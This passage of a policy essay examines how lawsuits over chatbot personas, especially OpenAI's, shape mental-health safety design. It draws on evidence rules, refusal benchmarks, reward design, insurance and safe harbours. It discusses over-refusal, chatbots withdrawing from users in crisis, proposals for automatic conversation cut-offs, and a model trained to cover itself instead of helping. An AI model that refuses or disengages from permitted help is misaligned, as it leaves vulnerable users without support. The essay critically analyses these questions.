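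Liability gives companies more reason to avoid ambitious studies than routine tests. Jurors might expect a company to check whether its model endorses delusions, but they would hardly expect it to follow users for a year to see whether a persona made them lonelier. The company could safely skip that study, but if it ran the study and the results were bad, plaintiffs could use them. OpenAI has still published a trial on loneliness and estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, so the risk of lawsuits has not stopped all such work, though outsiders cannot know which studies companies decided not to begin.

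### Whether a fix counts against the company

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging such improvements. A plaintiff may still use the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

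California's rule against evidence of later fixes is narrower, because *Ault v. International Harvester* lets jurors hear about them in strict liability cases. A man injured in a vehicle accident blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the maker later switched to a stronger metal. The Supreme Court of California thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

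Juries in the two suits over the Connecticut deaths of August 2025 could hear different evidence about the same chatbot. Suzanne Adams's estate is suing in state court, where jurors considering strict liability could hear that OpenAI retrained ChatGPT that October. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, where Rule 407 would normally exclude the retraining. Neither court's rule would exclude the withdrawal of the sycophantic update in April, because it happened before the deaths. If the state court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims will fail and the retraining will be much harder to use as evidence there too.

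The reasoning in *Ault* seems to suit chatbots, because a company that left a dangerous persona in place for hundreds of millions of users would risk far more than having a fix used as evidence against it. OpenAI made many changes after the Raines sued and described several of them in detail. The California rule seems more likely to discourage candour than repairs. A company could make its model less sycophantic but announce only that its replies were "more natural", so other developers would learn less from the change.

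### When a court writes the rules

Some plaintiffs seek court orders as well as money. In its complaint for Michael Lines, Tech Justice Law asks the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up, and to build in refusals that users cannot get around when they request such methods. It also seeks prominent warnings about psychological dependency and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

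Refusing to give information about methods is easy to defend, and the chatbot can do it kindly. Ending the conversation is more dangerous, because the user may have no one else to talk to at that moment. The complaint's wording also varies, and another passage asks for automatic termination for "self-harm content", which could include a woman explaining that she hurt herself years ago and wants to understand why. A court could reduce the danger by ordering OpenAI to meet a standard that clinicians had tested and letting the company choose how.

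An order to end conversations would also give up an advantage Weil claims for liability. A company that has to pay damages can look for the best way to prevent the harm, but one under a detailed court order must do what the order requires, even after its next model makes a better response possible. The audits and warnings are less likely to constrain a company in this way. Plaintiffs can influence design even without an order, by presenting hard refusals and automatic disengagement as the safer designs that OpenAI should have used.

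### Whether chatbots have become more guarded

In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such research, considers this study the strongest evidence on the subject. None of the chatbots directly answered the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The chatbots did much worse on the questions in between, and 404 Media reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions.

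McBain and his colleagues collected these answers in October 2024, before nearly all the lawsuits. Gemini was already much less likely than the other chatbots to answer directly, so a company can build a guarded chatbot without first being sued.

For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to three later OpenAI models and to Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

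| Model | Direct answers to high-risk questions | Direct answers to very-low-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in the RAND study | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 100% |
| Ash | 0% | 5.25% |

OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the Raines sued and the other two models in the months after. If the suits had made OpenAI steadily more defensive, the middle column should have fallen after GPT-5, but it rose and then fell part of the way back. The models also continued to answer every harmless question. Stamatis and colleagues tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, so the results do not reflect any extra safeguards in ChatGPT. Ash looks more like the chatbot that critics of liability fear, although a therapist might also respond to a factual question about suicide by asking why the person wants to know.

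*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a wider test, gave 20 models 610 conversations about mental health. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused any outright, at 1.6% and 0.5% of conversations respectively. None of the suits over personas described here is against Anthropic, and Fable 5's three refusals all concerned diseases such as Alzheimer's, so fear of these suits is a poor explanation for the refusals. However, only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, so the test is weak evidence about crises.

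The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot also scored slightly lower on this test than the models before them. Moonshot's score fell the most, even though the company is not a defendant in any of these suits. That counts against reading the declines as a sign of defensive training, as a critic of liability might.

Measured rates of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also depend on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in an older test, but 15% to 45% of those in a newer one designed to be difficult.

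Refusal rates can also miss cases where a chatbot politely withdraws from a conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a fully open-source model seldom invited people to keep talking after they disclosed a suicide risk. In a small survey reported in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), users gave refusals in mental health conversations an average rating of 3.64, and mental health professionals gave them 4.07, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Both groups thought the long-term effects were better than the immediate ones. These ratings don't support treating every refusal as an injury, especially since the examples came from news reports and Reddit posts that were mostly negative.

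### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI had begun to train its models away from refusals before the Raines sued. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. The new method scores the answer instead. One model rates how safe the answer is, another rates how helpful it is, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together:

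reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe but curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 earns 0.1. An answer that withholds the dangerous part but offers useful alternatives might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, earning 0.7. The formula therefore penalizes the model for coldness, though the law rarely penalizes the company for it.

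In a controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer when a request could have a harmless or harmful purpose. It also made safe answers to malicious requests more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. But Yuan and colleagues do not name self-harm among their topics, which include crime, erotica, hate speech and private data. Their results show that a company can train a model to be safer without making it refuse more, but not that OpenAI achieved this for users in crisis.

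*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models replied to social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, using other AI models to judge the replies. When the models received a response protocol written with clinicians, the share of replies with at least one risky feature fell in 22 of 24 comparisons. The models that had refused most often also refused less with the protocol. This result matches the version of the worked model with better detection, in which caution and engagement improve together. Automatic cut-offs are therefore not the only safe design available to a company responding to a lawsuit.

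### Lessons from doctors and implants

Medicine has better data on defensive behaviour, though it applies to chatbots only by analogy. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the US military health system. Active-duty service members could not sue over care in military hospitals, but their relatives could. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that some care was defensive but most was not. However, defensive doctors provide extra care, whereas a defensive chatbot may withhold help, which could hurt users more than wasted money would.

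Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a larger effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, lawsuits over jaw and breast implants spread from the manufacturers to their materials suppliers. Large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and inventors patented far fewer new ones. A leading AI developer might likewise refuse to supply models to a small company that makes companions for isolated people, especially since Judge Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. But the small company could use an openly available model instead, as Character.AI eventually did.

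Liability can also reduce the money available for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI supplier that is liable for accidents at the companies that use its technology. In the model, liability directly increases investment in safety, but it also lowers profits, which leaves everyone with less to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the costs of the accidents.

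### Better character or better transcripts

Juries judge transcripts, so a company may train its chatbot to produce transcripts that look good. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) worry about what a model learns from such training. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was not in the person's interest, Claude might conclude that it "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". It could then behave selfishly in situations unrelated to mental health. This is a hypothesis about one narrow rule, but it fits experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it hostile in other contexts.

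When Goel and colleagues told AI models that a post was about suicide or self-harm but gave no guidance on how to reply, the models often refused less without becoming safer. On one set of posts, the share of replies from Google's Gemma model with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some replies recommended irrelevant or unreliable sources of support. A juror skimming such a reply might think the chatbot had recognised the danger and offered help, even though the help would be useless to the person who needed it.

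Liability may also lead companies to focus training on the harms that result in lawsuits. Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that chatbots have become better at responding to suicidal thoughts but still struggle with most other mental health conditions. Press coverage could explain this as well as litigation could, and suicidal statements may be easier to recognise. Still, a company trying to reduce its legal risk would probably work on responses to suicidal thoughts first.

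Specific training can still be useful. Anthropic acknowledges that rules can make a model's actions more predictable, which is valuable when a user is in danger. Its alignment researchers report that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that teaching a model why some actions are better than others can be more effective. A developer could therefore respond to a lawsuit by teaching the model why a frightened man needs his doctor, as well as what to say to him. Outsiders could check whether this had worked by testing the chatbot on problems that no plaintiff had raised, such as whether it encourages a user's eating disorder or praises a ruinous business plan.

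### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Miers and Yeh suggest that legislators consider a liability shield like Section 230 to encourage investment in better chatbots. In the worked model, complete protection would return the company to the first row, where it makes its chatbot as agreeable as possible. A narrower safe harbour could remove the penalty for research but keep the one for harm.

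In health care, a 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot use those analyses in court, though they can still use the patient's ordinary medical records. A similar rule for chatbots might protect a company's voluntary study of loneliness while still letting plaintiffs use chat logs, routine tests and records of training choices. But the rule would also hide some of the documents that make litigation useful. It might be better to let plaintiffs see the study but bar them from using it to seek punitive damages if the company had reported the danger promptly and acted on it.

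Legislators could instead protect companies that follow an approved protocol for users in crisis. The results from Goel and colleagues make this more plausible than it was a year earlier, but their study used AI judges to score single replies and did not follow real users. The protection should therefore expire unless the company keeps showing that the protocol works on its latest models. Catherine Sharkey's proposal in Lawfare to combine close monitoring before release with lawsuits afterwards would fit well with this approach.

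*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about AI lawyers, explains that a company has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it can pay. For example, the winning bid for Character.AI's platform was just over $32 million, so a $200 million verdict would have threatened its owners little more than a $50 million one. A law requiring insurance would address this problem by making victims more likely to receive compensation and letting the insurer charge less for a chatbot that had passed good tests.

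According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil has proposed requirements of this kind that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, along with punitive damages for uninsurable risks. But capability is a poor guide to how dangerous a persona is. Most of the early plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. A better basis for the requirement would be the number of children and vulnerable adults who use a chatbot.

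Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks who can reduce the risk that remains after reasonable precautions, and who can insure it. He thinks automatic liability would not suit AI financial advisers, because a market crash hurts all their clients at once. Chatbot developers can do much more to reduce the risk of a bad persona than a financial adviser can do about a crash. But an update can reach every user in one weekend, so an insurer could face many claims at once and might limit its coverage.

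Insurers would also share the company's bias. They pay when someone wins a lawsuit over a chatbot that was too affectionate, but not when a cold answer drives someone away. An insurer that set prices by lawsuits alone would therefore reward defensive design. Regulators could counter this by requiring insurers to consider unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones. Measuring both need not be expensive. Flathers and colleagues point out that a developer that already runs OpenAI's HealthBench test can calculate a separate mental health score from its stored results.
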